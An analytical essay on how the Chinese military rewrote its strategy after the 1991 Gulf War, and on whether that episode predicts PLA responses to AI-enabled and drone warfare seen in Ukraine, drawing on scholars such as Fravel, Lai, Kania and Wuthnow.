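# The Chinese military's response to the 1991 Gulf War as an analogy for responses to AI warfare

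## How the Gulf War changed Chinese military strategy, 1991–1993

In early 1991, Chinese officers watched a coalition led by the United States use precision weapons, stealth aircraft and heavy electronic jamming to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks. In January 1993, China adopted a new military strategy of preparing for wars of that kind. Analysts now use the episode to predict how China and other rivals of the United States will respond to the drones and artificial intelligence (AI) used in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Whether the comparison works depends first on what happened in China between 1991 and 1993, and why.

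China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, are called the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and their senior officers are party members. The party's Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the PLA and sets its strategy by adopting a "strategic guideline". *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel 2018) lists four parts of a guideline: the expected opponent, the probable region of the decisive fighting, the kind of war to prepare for, and the general principles for using force. Fravel counts nine guidelines issued between 1949 and 2014 and classes only those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes, meaning that they required the PLA to change its doctrine, structure and training.

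### Local wars without a way to fight them

From 1956 the PLA prepared to meet an American landing in the north-east, and from 1980 a Soviet armoured invasion from the north. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, judged that the danger of total war had receded, and the CMC announced a cut of one million soldiers. The remaining danger was local war, a war limited in area and aims, such as a clash over a border or an island. In December 1988 the CMC adopted a guideline for "dealing with local wars and military conflicts". It did not describe how the PLA would fight such a war, or with what forces, and Fravel argues that the CMC filled this gap only after the Gulf War.

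The PLA had already encountered this problem in March 1988, when a Chinese flotilla overwhelmed a small Vietnamese one within minutes near a disputed atoll in the South China Sea. The Chinese ships then had to leave at once because the atoll was within range of Vietnam's fighter-bombers but out of range of China's land-based fighters. Sherman Lai (2016), in *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*, describes the skirmish as one sign of the PLA's poor condition. Much of its equipment used technology from the 1940s and 1950s, its soldiers were underpaid, and its budget had not grown during a period of rapid inflation.

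Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The coalition's campaign to expel it, Operation Desert Storm, began on 17 January 1991 with 38 days of bombing, followed by a ground offensive of about 100 hours. In *Chinese Lessons from Other Peoples' Wars* (2011), edited by Scobell, David Lai and Kamphausen, the analyst Dean Cheng gives American losses as 148 killed in action. Of Iraq's 43 divisions, only five to seven could still attack when the fighting stopped.

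Iraq's air defences used Soviet technology of the 1960s and 1970s, newer than much of what the PLA owned, so Chinese air-defence specialists had reason to study how those defences failed. According to the articles that Lai surveys, jamming, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft knocked out the network linking radars, commanders and missile batteries as soon as the war began, and Iraq could not organise a national defence without it. Several of the specialists thought surface-to-air missiles could still work if engineers made them more resistant to jamming and better at detecting stealthy aircraft. Others blamed Iraq's dependence on imported systems, which had left it unable to develop its own.

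### From the study of March 1991 to the speech of January 1993

In early March 1991, days after the ceasefire, the CMC ordered an army-wide study of the war and of the countermeasures China should adopt. Liu Huaqing, a former navy commander who handled equipment on the CMC, told colleagues that "our past considerations were correct, but a new situation has occurred". Fravel finds that participants in the meetings that followed concluded that high technology had become a decisive factor in battle, that China would probably face a local, high-technology war like the Gulf War, and that it was badly unprepared for one. In June 1991 Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary and chairman of the CMC, said, "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment."

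Jiang had trained as an electrical engineer and once run the ministry of electronic industries. According to Lai, Jiang joined the specialists' discussions that June and repeated much of what they said about electronic warfare, but went further. Their proposals were mostly about protection, while Jiang also wanted offensive weapons and the capacity to deter, at a price a poor economy could afford.

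The General Staff Department, which drafts strategy for the CMC, connected the war to the guideline. Its 1991 report on the Gulf War recommended more research on military strategy. In January 1992 it sent the CMC a second report, on China's security situation, and Chi Haotian, the chief of the general staff, said this analysis mattered for choosing the correct strategy. By then the PLA had identified its problems and had officers who wanted to fix them, but the CMC took another year to adopt a new guideline.

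Fravel attributes the delay to divisions in the party leadership. After the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the leadership split over what had caused them. Deng wanted to continue market reform, but conservatives such as Chen Yun blamed reform for the unrest, and party meetings in 1990 and 1991 ended without agreement on economic policy. The dispute drew in the army. Investigators found 111 officers guilty of breaches of discipline and courts martial tried 21, including a general who had refused to enforce martial law. Political indoctrination took up much of the PLA's attention. The half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing gained control of appointments and reshuffled personnel on a large scale, which set them against the more professionally minded commanders.

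Deng broke the deadlock by touring southern China in early 1992 and appealing for reform, bypassing the party's bureaucracy. By the summer most of the leadership had come to support him. The party congress of October 1992 endorsed a "socialist market economy", Yang Shangkun retired, Yang Baibing lost his military posts, and the party formed a new CMC. Deng brought in Zhang Zhen, the 78-year-old head of the PLA's National Defense University, as a vice-chairman. Zhang had chaired seminars on the Gulf War as soon as it ended and, Lai reports, called the coalition's victory a revolution in military thought.

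Jiang then told the new CMC that it had to settle its strategic guideline, and Zhang Zhen took charge of the work. Zhang Wannian, the new chief of the general staff, formed a working group to decide whom the PLA would fight, where, in what kind of war, and how. Most of the answers came from a symposium in Beijing on 4–5 December 1992, where participants agreed that the PLA should prepare for local wars on China's periphery and that these would be high-technology wars. Zhang Zhen cited the Gulf War as the representative example.

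The participants had more trouble with the fourth question. China's traditional answer was to strike only after the enemy had struck, and to win with inferior equipment. They kept both principles, and Zhang Wannian proposed two additions. The first was "fists", highly mobile naval, air and conventional missile forces that could reach a crisis quickly. The second was "assassin's maces", a few carefully chosen advanced weapons that could subdue a stronger enemy. The working group finished its report on 31 December, and Jiang turned it into his speech of 13 January 1993, which established the new guideline.

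Under that guideline the PLA had to prepare to win "local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions", meaning wars fought with the kinds of precision weapons, sensors and electronic warfare seen in the Gulf. The focus moved to the south-east, because Jiang named preventing a major step towards Taiwanese independence as the main task. The main form of fighting became joint operations, in which army, navy, air and missile forces fight under one plan and command. Liu Huaqing later described a shift from long defensive battles in the interior to short, decisive operations on the coasts and borders, and from ground warfare to combined action by three services, with much more weight on the air and the sea. Jiang also required military modernisation to serve economic development, which came first. Reforming doctrine, structure and training to carry out these changes took the rest of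 the decade and longer.

### Why the strategy changed when it did

China rewrote its military strategy in 1993, when its leaders were calling their regional surroundings the "best ever". The timing is odd because a state usually rewrites its strategy after a new enemy has appeared or it has lost a war.

Fravel argues that a major change in military strategy requires both a shift in the conduct of warfare and a united party. A war that involves a great power, or a client armed with a great power's weapons, can reveal such a shift. Other states then have a reason to change strategy even if nobody threatens them, especially if the new way of fighting exposes a gap between what their forces can do and what a future war would demand. Countries that modernise late should be particularly attentive, since they have little money to waste on the wrong forces. Party unity matters because leaders who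 agree on basic policy and on who holds authority can leave military affairs to senior officers, who adjust the strategy. When the leaders are divided, officers get pulled into political campaigns and factional fights, which delays any change in strategy.

An earlier case fits the pattern well. After the fast and very lethal tank battles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the general Su Yu argued that the PLA could no longer plan to lure Soviet columns deep into China and wear them down. Soviet divisions had stood along the border since 1969, so China had both a threat and an argument for changing its strategy. But the party was still in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, and then in a struggle over who would succeed Mao Zedong. The CMC dropped the old strategy only in 1980, once Deng had won. Still, three major changes are a small number to base a theory on, and Fravel concedes that party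 unity is hard to measure. The 1964 guideline does not fit at all, because Mao imposed it himself, which Fravel attributes to domestic politics.

Lai instead sees the new strategy of 1993 as above all a response to Taiwan. The end of the Cold War had removed the three-way balance with Washington and Moscow that had helped China manage the issue, Taiwan was becoming a democracy in which a pro-independence party could win power, and in 1992 the United States sold the island 150 F-16 fighters. Liu Huaqing's planning staff had identified Taiwan as a prominent challenge in work that began in March 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait. If Lai is right, China did have a threat to respond to, despite its "best ever" surroundings.

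The two accounts can be reconciled because they answer different questions on Zhang Wannian's list. Taiwan explains the opponent and the region, while the Gulf War explains the kind of war. An army worried about Taiwan in 1988 could have prepared for an old-fashioned amphibious assault, but the Gulf War persuaded Chinese officers that a fight over the island would begin with high-technology weapons. Jiang combined these concerns in his speech, saying that a future regional conflict might be a high-technology confrontation from the start and that one could break out over Taiwan.

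Lai also gives the succession a more active role, because Jiang needed a strategy of his own to consolidate his position. Jiang had spent three years overshadowed by stronger figures and had only just won Deng's full backing to command the PLA. Both scholars treat October 1992 as the turning point, but Fravel argues that the end of the party's quarrel freed the officers to do their work, while Lai emphasizes that it left a new leader who wanted a new strategy. The documents are consistent with both explanations, and both could be true.

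A passage in Liu Huaqing's memoir, which Lai quotes, is harder to reconcile with Fravel's argument. Liu recalled that the General Staff proposed a new guideline in the early 1990s, and that a CMC meeting under Yang Shangkun discussed it and reached some consensus. Yang considered the matter secret and had it circulated only down to the military regions. He left the CMC in October 1992, so the meeting took place before then, while the party was probably still divided. Perhaps disunity delayed only the open adoption of a new strategy, not agreement on its content. That would be a weaker claim than Fravel's, but his argument could survive it, because the army could hardly have reorganised its training and structure around a text that most of it never saw.

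It is unclear how far to trust Liu, because he wrote years later and Lai thinks he was unhappy with the 1993 strategy and kept his distance from it. This whole reconstruction relies on memoirs, official biographies and selected speeches. Scobell and colleagues warn that the PLA does not officially report what it learns from foreign wars, so outsiders have to piece its lessons together from scattered publications.

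Another difficulty, according to Cheng, is that some of the ideas in the 1993 guideline were older than the Gulf War. The PLA had begun to adjust its organisation in the mid-1980s after studying the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the American war in Vietnam and the British campaign in the Falklands. It held army-wide conferences on campaign theory in 1986 and 1988, and made joint operations a topic of study in August 1987. Lai adds that a few military researchers were by then re-examining the air campaigns of the Second World War, although the army had long treated air power as secondary. Liu's remark in March 1991 that "past considerations were correct" suggests that he, at least, saw continuity.

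Chinese officers already had the idea of joint operations before Desert Storm. The war demonstrated it on a scale that sceptics in the PLA could not dismiss, and the reformers used that demonstration. Lai describes Liu as exploiting the war to argue for better weapons. The CMC might have filled the blank in the 1988 guideline in much the same way without the war, only more slowly. But by 1991 the reformers had been making their case for years, and none of it had yet become strategy.

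### Whether the PLA read the war correctly

US defence secretary Dick Cheney wrote in the foreword to the Pentagon's report on the war, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that "Potential adversaries will study this war no less diligently than we." At first, those adversaries had to rely largely on what the winners had published, some of which was inflated.

Chinese writers put great weight on precision-guided munitions, which are bombs and missiles that can be steered to a target, either automatically or by a crew. According to a Chinese estimate in Cheng's chapter, these made up 8 per cent of the weapons used in the war but destroyed 40 per cent of the high-value targets. There is good evidence that guided weapons were more effective. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, calculated that laser-guided bombs hit bridges 60 per cent of the time, compared with fewer than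 one in 14 for unguided bombs.

The 40 per cent figure is harder to support. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, checked the claims of the Pentagon and the manufacturers against the combat data. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it destroyed. The coalition used both kinds against every category of target, so any estimate of the share destroyed by guided weapons alone is close to guesswork. GAO also found that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit with 41 to 60 per cent of its bombs, not the 80 per cent the Air Force had reported, and that sensors advertised as all-weather worked poorly through cloud, smoke and dust. It cautioned that the war's unusual conditions limited the lessons anyone could draw from it.

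The Air Force's supporters were furious. An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *GAO Launches a Dud*, complained that an earlier summary of the same evaluation gave readers the impression that stealth and guided weapons did no better than older and cheaper systems. The magazine represents an interested party, but GAO itself allowed that the performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented". Much of the quarrel was about what the United States should buy. The PLA had nothing like the F-117, so it mattered little to the PLA whether the aircraft hit with eight bombs in ten or with five. The PLA was right that it lagged behind, even if it relied on exaggerated figures to judge how far.

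*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) raises a more serious objection by disputing what technology did in the war at all. Biddle wants to explain why only 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war. He uses the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a five-volume study that the US Air Force commissioned, and a minute-by-minute reconstruction of one tank engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and Biddle counts at least 600 of them in units that resisted, which he takes as evidence that bombing had not already won the war. He also argues that the coalition's superior tanks do not explain its low losses, because the US Marines, mostly in tanks of 1960s design, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, American units with the best tanks usually lost to a skilled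 opposing force that simulated Iraq's Soviet-made T-72s.

Iraqi incompetence alone doesn't explain the result either, since other armies had fought as badly without losing so lopsidedly. Biddle argues that differences in skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Iraq's Republican Guard heaped sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, which gave no protection and made their positions visible from thousands of metres away. Its outposts gave no warning of the American approach. These mistakes would have been serious against older weapons, but they were ruinous against thermal sights and guns that could kill at 3,000 metres. At 73 Easting, a single American troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Biddle argues that a well-prepared defender would have denied the attackers most of these opportunities.

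The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) applies this argument to the PLA, saying that Chinese officers learned from the war that they needed joint operations and advanced technology, but missed the contribution of skill and training. The PLA did give skill less weight than technology. When Zhang Wannian set out what it needed in December 1992, he named mobile forces and a few powerful weapons. But the PLA did not overlook skill entirely. The reforms that followed the 1993 guideline included better-quality personnel and new training programmes, and joint operations are largely a matter of skill. Jiang also counted the collapse of Iraqi will among the causes of the defeat.

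That may have been the better answer for the war the PLA had in mind. Biddle's evidence comes from ground troops defending prepared positions in a desert. Digging in properly and posting sentries would have protected Chinese soldiers from some of what happened to the Iraqis, but it would not have helped them threaten Taiwan across a strait 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, against an air force and navy that Lai judges were superior to China's at the time.

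## How China rebuilt its forces and turned to AI, 1993–2022

The CMC adopted its new strategy less than two years after the Gulf War, but the PLA took far longer to become able to carry it out. The 1993 guideline made joint operations the main form of fighting, yet China did not announce the commands to run them until November 2015. Within months, Chinese officers were discussing AI as the basis of the next kind of war.

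### From the 1993 guideline to joint commands

Training changed first, with a new programme that the General Staff Department issued for the whole army in December 1995. In January 1999 the CMC issued new operations regulations and seven outlines for campaigns, the linked series of battles that make up a war or a large part of one. According to Fravel, the PLA used these texts to rewrite its doctrine around joint operations. The previous regulations had focused on infantry, tanks and artillery fighting together. The six years between the 1993 guideline and the new regulations was not slow by the PLA's standards, because the previous regulations came out in 1988, eight years after the 1980 guideline.

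The PLA also cut 700,000 troops in two rounds, in 1997 and 2003. The ground forces fell by 19 per cent and the navy and air force by 11 per cent each, and many army divisions became smaller brigades. In 1998 the PLA set up a General Armaments Department to improve how it designed and bought weapons.

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 then led Chinese officers to narrow their idea of what high technology meant. Jiang said in December 2000 that the main characteristic of high technology in war was "informationization", the use of information technology in every part of military operations. Some of the evidence came from the Gulf War. Dean Cheng, in the volume edited by Scobell and colleagues, cites Chinese estimates that satellites supplied 90 per cent of US strategic intelligence in that war. In June 2004 the CMC revised the guideline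 to "local wars under informationized conditions". The PLA calls this kind of war, in which networks and information are decisive, informationized warfare.

Fravel classes the 2004 revision as minor because it refined the 1993 strategy without replacing it. The PLA also carried out the revision less thoroughly than the 1993 strategy, and never issued the new combat regulations and twelve joint campaign outlines it had begun to draft. The commanders of all the services did join the CMC for the first time in September 2004, which weakened the army's dominance. In December 2013 Xi Jinping, by then China's leader, said of the command system for joint operations that "problems have not been fundamentally resolved".

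In the summer of 2014 the CMC changed the guideline again, to "informationized local wars". Fravel finds no new shift in warfare that prompted the change and thinks the CMC made it mainly to justify the reorganisation that followed in November 2015. Those reforms replaced seven military regions with five joint theatre commands, broke up the powerful general departments, gave the ground forces a separate headquarters for the first time and cut another 300,000 troops.

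The PLA took about two years after Desert Storm to adopt a new strategy, eight to issue new doctrine and nearly 25 to set up joint commands. Part of the delay was probably deliberate, since Jiang had put economic development first. The 1991 case supports the claim that China responds quickly to foreign wars only if one counts the new strategy and leaves out the slower changes to doctrine and command.

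### Missiles in place of an air force

The PLA moved faster on precision strike, without copying the American method. The coalition had bombed Iraq from aircraft for weeks, which China could not do over Taiwan. In another chapter of the volume edited by Scobell and colleagues, Christopher Twomey quotes the military historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, who describe the modernisation of China's air force as a failure. Twomey infers that Chinese leaders expected to wait a decade or two before they could control the sky over Taiwan.

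The PLA gave the job to its missile force, the Second Artillery, whose role had traditionally been nuclear. A conventionally armed ballistic missile can cross the Taiwan Strait without control of the air, and defenders have trouble stopping it. In a 2004 manual, the force's planners aimed to get through enemy air defences, hit targets deep in the rear and help seize control of the air and sea. A 2006 PLA textbook describes using missiles to close airfields and ports. If missiles wreck Taiwan's runways, its fighters cannot take off, and China's weaker air force faces less opposition. The drawback is cost, because each missile can be used only once, while an aircraft can return with more bombs.

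The PLA mostly did not follow Iraq's example in using such missiles. Iraq fired about 500 missiles at Iranian cities during the war of 1980–88, killing some 2,000 people, and in 1991 it fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Chinese writers admired the fear these attacks caused, but Twomey finds little in the 2004 manual about attacking cities. Iraq struck Israel to widen the war, whereas China would want to keep a war over Taiwan small.

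The PLA's lessons from Iraq were more practical. Iraqi crews kept launching missiles while American aircraft hunted them, which gave Chinese commanders confidence in mobile launchers. The threat from the air also strengthened the case for solid fuel, which lets crews fire sooner. The PLA thus based its choice of targets and its demand for accuracy on the American campaign, but used the same kind of weapon as the Iraqis.

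Twomey calls the PLA's choice of missiles innovation, but the PLA may have chosen them partly because it had the factories and the experts. Missiles were among the most advanced products of Chinese industry, and the early work on conventional ones, in the 1980s, had mainly commercial motives. Twomey allows for both explanations and admits that the evidence on how the PLA develops doctrine is thin.

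The dates also make it harder to attribute the missile buildup directly to the Gulf War. The Second Artillery worked out its concept of a conventional missile campaign only in 1998. Mark Stokes, another analyst whom Twomey cites, places the decision to speed up production in 1999, after NATO had begun bombing Yugoslavia. The Pentagon counted about 400 of the missiles aimed mainly at Taiwan in 2003, 800 in 2007 and 1,100 in 2010. Even then, in Twomey's judgement, much of the arsenal had limited accuracy, so it fell short of the precision that the doctrine called for.

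Ordinary troops also had to learn new drills. In the 1970s the PLA trained for "three attacks, three defends", which meant attacking tanks, aircraft and paratroopers and defending against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 2001, Cheng reports, troops were training to attack cruise missiles, stealth aircraft and helicopters, and to defend against precision strikes, jamming and surveillance. Everything on the new list had featured in Desert Storm, and here too the PLA was learning to counter American weapons that it mostly could not yet match.

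### A form of war that nobody had yet fought

In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania reports that the result prompted high-level seminars in the PLA. Chinese strategists had long learned from foreign wars, but in Kania's account this match influenced their thinking about AI more. One commentator likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The CMC's Joint Staff Department took the victory as evidence that AI could help commanders plan and decide.

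American plans were the other stimulus. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to regain a military advantage through AI, robotics and related technologies. They also studied Deep Green, a US research project of the mid-2000s to build software that would predict how a battle might develop and offer the commander options. In 1991 Chinese officers had studied the results of a war, but now they were drawing on a game and another military's plans. No war had yet shown that AI could give an army the kind of advantage that precision weapons had given the coalition.

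The PLA calls the coming form of war "intelligentized warfare", meaning war built on AI and autonomous systems. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a CNA study, surveyed 52 articles from party, government and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers never explicitly defined the term, but they described a more advanced stage of warfare in which armed forces use AI in everything they do and combine human with machine intelligence. Data, algorithms and computing power would be the essential resources, and some writers expected war to become a contest between algorithms.

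They disagreed about how much people would still do. Most expected humans to remain in command, especially of strategy, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Many of them drew on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority thought combat would become so fast and complex that machines would eventually replace humans altogether. Kania had found that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with decisions made at machine speed.

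In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government described war as moving from its informationized form towards an intelligentized one. Two years later, Bassler and Noon (2021) noted in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had still not adopted a definition of intelligentized war, let alone a formal plan. In December 1992, by contrast, Zhang Zhen could point to the Gulf War when he told strategists what a high-technology war would look like.

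### The hope of overtaking the United States

Kania links the Chinese interest in AI to the earlier "revolution in military affairs", the change in warfare brought by information technology, precision weapons and stealth. The United States had led that revolution, and the PLA had struggled to keep up. Its officers feared that AI would open another "generational gap", but they also saw a chance to get ahead.

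Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He also used a phrase from driving, "overtaking on the bend". A car can pass a faster one on a bend by taking the inside line, and a military that trails in the old technology might likewise pass the leader when the technology changes.

Kania thought the hope was realistic. The United States had begun the previous revolution with an uncontested lead, but private companies were now making most of the advances in AI, and China had strong AI companies. It also had huge amounts of data and, from July 2017, a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the state was trying to move civilian advances quickly into the armed forces.

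Kania also found a precedent in the Soviet Union, whose theorists were the first to work out what sensors linked to precision weapons could do in war, although the United States had better technology. The PLA might likewise be the first to understand how to fight with AI. But the precedent is awkward for China, because the Soviet Union gained little from having the idea first, while American forces were able to put it into practice in the Gulf.

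Fravel explains the strategy of 1993 as the response of a late-modernising country that watched other countries fight a war and saw what it lacked. This episode does not fit that explanation. Fravel treats the long-term promise of a new technology as a separate motive for changing strategy, and limits it to the most advanced states, which have the money and industry to develop the technology themselves. If that promise was the PLA's motive, China was now acting like a leading military power, which it had not been in 1991.

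PLA commanders still tended to keep decisions at the top and distrust their subordinates, and Kania suggested that AI might appeal to them as a way to avoid relying on poorly trained people. But AI systems often need more skilled operators, so an army that buys them to make up for a lack of skill may be unable to use them well.

Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that the systems China described as autonomous or intelligentized had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. Bassler and Noon were unsure whether China was close to a military revolution or "merely stumbling along" in parallel with American ideas since the Cold War.

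### The obstacles Chinese specialists named

Chinese specialists had doubts of their own. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16. Like Liu, the specialists tended to believe that AI gave China a chance to overtake the United States. But most thought the Americans were ahead, at a time when many American officials feared that China was.

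A shortage of usable data was a basic difficulty. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that the PLA had not fought a war for more than four decades, so it had no combat data to train its systems on, and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of real fighting. Chinese officers learned from published accounts of another country's war in 1991, but a system that recognises targets needs sensor recordings, which the armies that fought are unlikely to share.

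The writers were also reluctant to trust the technology. They worried that nobody could explain how a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, reached its conclusions, and that an enemy could fool it with specially designed inputs. They also worried that soldiers might ignore such a system or rely on it too much. Several feared that a failure could start a war or make one worse, and one explicitly urged caution in using military AI at all.

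Even a reliable program would have depended on equipment that the specialists considered inadequate. The vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that the country's sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others wrote that drones lost contact with their operators under jamming, and that information from vehicles and aircraft could not reach a processing centre in time. The PLA also lacked common technical standards and good ways to test AI weapons. Its services still had trouble sharing data, a version of the old problem of joint operations, years after the PLA had created the theatre commands.

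Bresnick warns that some authors may not have known about the PLA's most advanced work, and that those who did could not have written about it. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counts recommendations for future research as signs of present weakness. That is reasonable, though some of these recommendations may be ordinary research proposals rather than admissions of failure. The bleakest assessment came from a group at Tsinghua University, who wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick thinks this may have been exaggerated, and earlier CSET research had found that the PLA was already acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance and target recognition.

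## What the Chinese military has learned from Ukraine, 2022–2026

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 went badly from the start, and within weeks analysts in the United States, Taiwan and Australia were listing what the PLA would learn from it. The obvious precedent was the Gulf War, which had led China to change its strategy. Iraq had lost that war with equipment much like the PLA's. Now Russia was struggling while using a type of unit that the PLA had copied, the combined-arms battalion, which mixes infantry, tanks and supporting troops and can manoeuvre on its own.

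In *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* (2022), Joel Wuthnow, who studies the PLA at the US National Defense University, warned against simply expecting the PLA to respond to the war in Ukraine as it had to the Gulf War. He argued that such forecasts rest on three assumptions.

Forecasters assume that China's senior officers are willing to learn. Liu Huaqing was willing in 1991, when the PLA was weak and its leaders knew it. After three decades of modernisation, his successors might be too confident or too attached to their existing plans, and might dismiss Ukraine as a land war with little bearing on Taiwan. Forecasters also assume that the PLA plans rationally, ranking lessons by importance and accepting unpopular changes. Wuthnow thought it "possible, and perhaps likely" that each service would instead find lessons that justified what it already wanted, such as more soldiers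 for the ground forces. Finally, forecasters assume that a better-prepared PLA would affect whether China uses force. But Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan in a crisis whether or not the PLA was ready, or hold back for fear of sanctions however much it had improved.

The assumption about the use of force is more about whether a government goes to war than about whether its army learns, and an army can learn a great deal without changing its government's views on war. The assumptions about open-minded officers and rational planning are easier to check, at least roughly, against what the PLA has done since 2022.

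### Lessons that confirmed existing plans

Wuthnow classed most of the supposed lessons as "reinforcing lessons", meaning they confirmed what the PLA had already planned. Five of the six foreign assessments he compared predicted that Russia's poor coordination would make the PLA focus more on joint operations, which it had been working towards since 1993. Russia's failure gave the PLA reason to look for remaining weaknesses, such as the lack of permanent joint headquarters below the theatre commands, but not to change direction.

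Nuclear threats are another example. Russia raised the alert status of its nuclear forces and the United States stayed out of the fighting, so the threats seemed to be one of the few things Russia had done well. But Michael Chase and Arthur Chan of the RAND Corporation found in 2016 that Chinese strategists were already discussing such signals as a way to keep the United States out of a war.

Wuthnow contrasted these with a few possible "pivotal lessons", which would force the PLA to reconsider its assumptions. The most important was that a war over Taiwan could last longer than Chinese doctrine assumes. The doctrine expects resistance to crumble soon after a successful landing, but Ukraine's resistance suggested that the PLA might have to fight on in Taiwan's cities, against a larger coalition than it expected. It would then need plans for the months after the landing, bigger stockpiles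 and fewer foreign parts in its supply chains. Wuthnow also thought the PLA might question whether its small brigades and battalions had enough staff for intense fighting, and study how to disguise an invasion as an exercise more convincingly than Russia had.

All this was about what the PLA might learn. By September 2022, its officers had published almost nothing on the war's implications for China, possibly because they had instructions not to criticise Russia. Sugiura Yasuyuki had more material when he wrote *The Lessons of the Russo-Ukrainian War for the Chinese People's Liberation Army* for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies as the war entered its fourth year. He used commentaries in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, along with PLA textbooks and reports in the Chinese, Hong Kong and Japanese media. He knew of no official PLA document that assessed the war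 as a whole.

Sugiura concluded that the PLA's doctrine and operational concepts had changed little, unlike after the 1991 Gulf War. The war in Ukraine had drawn attention to drones, cyberspace, electronic warfare and the manipulation of opinion, all of which the PLA's ideas of informationized and intelligentized warfare already emphasised. The *PLA Daily* mentioned intelligentized warfare more often after the invasion, but the PLA had not adopted it as a new doctrine. Zhao Xiaozhuo, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, treated the war as a contest between old and new doctrine, writing that Ukraine's forces operated in ways similar to informationized warfare while Russia's retained traces of the mechanised warfare of the industrial age.

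Zhao's reading is convenient for the PLA and omits contrary evidence. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, describes informationized wars as moving towards small and medium-sized precision operations with low costs and low risks. PLA planners hope to win quickly by finding and striking the critical points in an enemy's military system. A war of attrition in its fourth year gives that hope little support. A Chinese officer could conclude that Russia had carried out the right idea badly, or that the idea was too optimistic. Sugiura's finding is about what the PLA concluded, but the war may have contradicted more of its doctrine than its writers admitted.

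Doctrine stayed stable, but Sugiura found that the war was forcing adjustments in the party's policies and the PLA's operations. The comparison with 1991 needs some care, because new doctrine was slow to follow Desert Storm too. The quicker response to that war was the 1993 guideline, and the war in Ukraine had produced no equivalent by the time Sugiura wrote.

### The break-up of the Strategic Support Force

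In April 2024, the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which contained its space, cyber and electronic-warfare units, and created an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. This is the strongest candidate for a large organisational change prompted by the war in Ukraine. Defense One (2024) attributed it partly to the war, arguing that the fighting had shown how much drones, jamming and precision strikes depend on integrated networks.

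The argument infers a cause mostly from a resemblance, though the timing also fits. The war showed that networks matter, and the PLA then created a force to support its networks. But the PLA had considered networks important long before the war. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which Wuthnow quotes, called information dominance the "foundation for seizing battlefield initiative" and warned that control of the air and sea would be difficult without it. The split also partly followed existing divisions within the old force.

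Wuthnow predicted that the Strategic Support Force would cite Ukraine to ask for more money. The force's abolition suggests that the CMC was unhappy with the organisation itself, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the war. The war could well have strengthened an existing case for a separate Information Support Force.

### Learning from a drone war

None of the eight lessons in Wuthnow's comparison of foreign assessments concerned drones, but the war soon changed. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, and Ukraine's forces were using more than 200,000 a month.

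An FPV drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Some now trail an optical fibre that carries the signal, so the enemy cannot jam the link, but a person still flies them. In AI-enabled drones, software does some of the pilot's work. *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relayed a Ukrainian intelligence report that Russia's V2U attack drones could search for and select targets on their own. Both armies have also experimented with swarms, in which software coordinates many drones at once. But FPV drones still dominated the battlefield in the spring of 2026, so a Chinese unit that copies what works in Ukraine is mostly learning to use or stop remotely piloted weapons.

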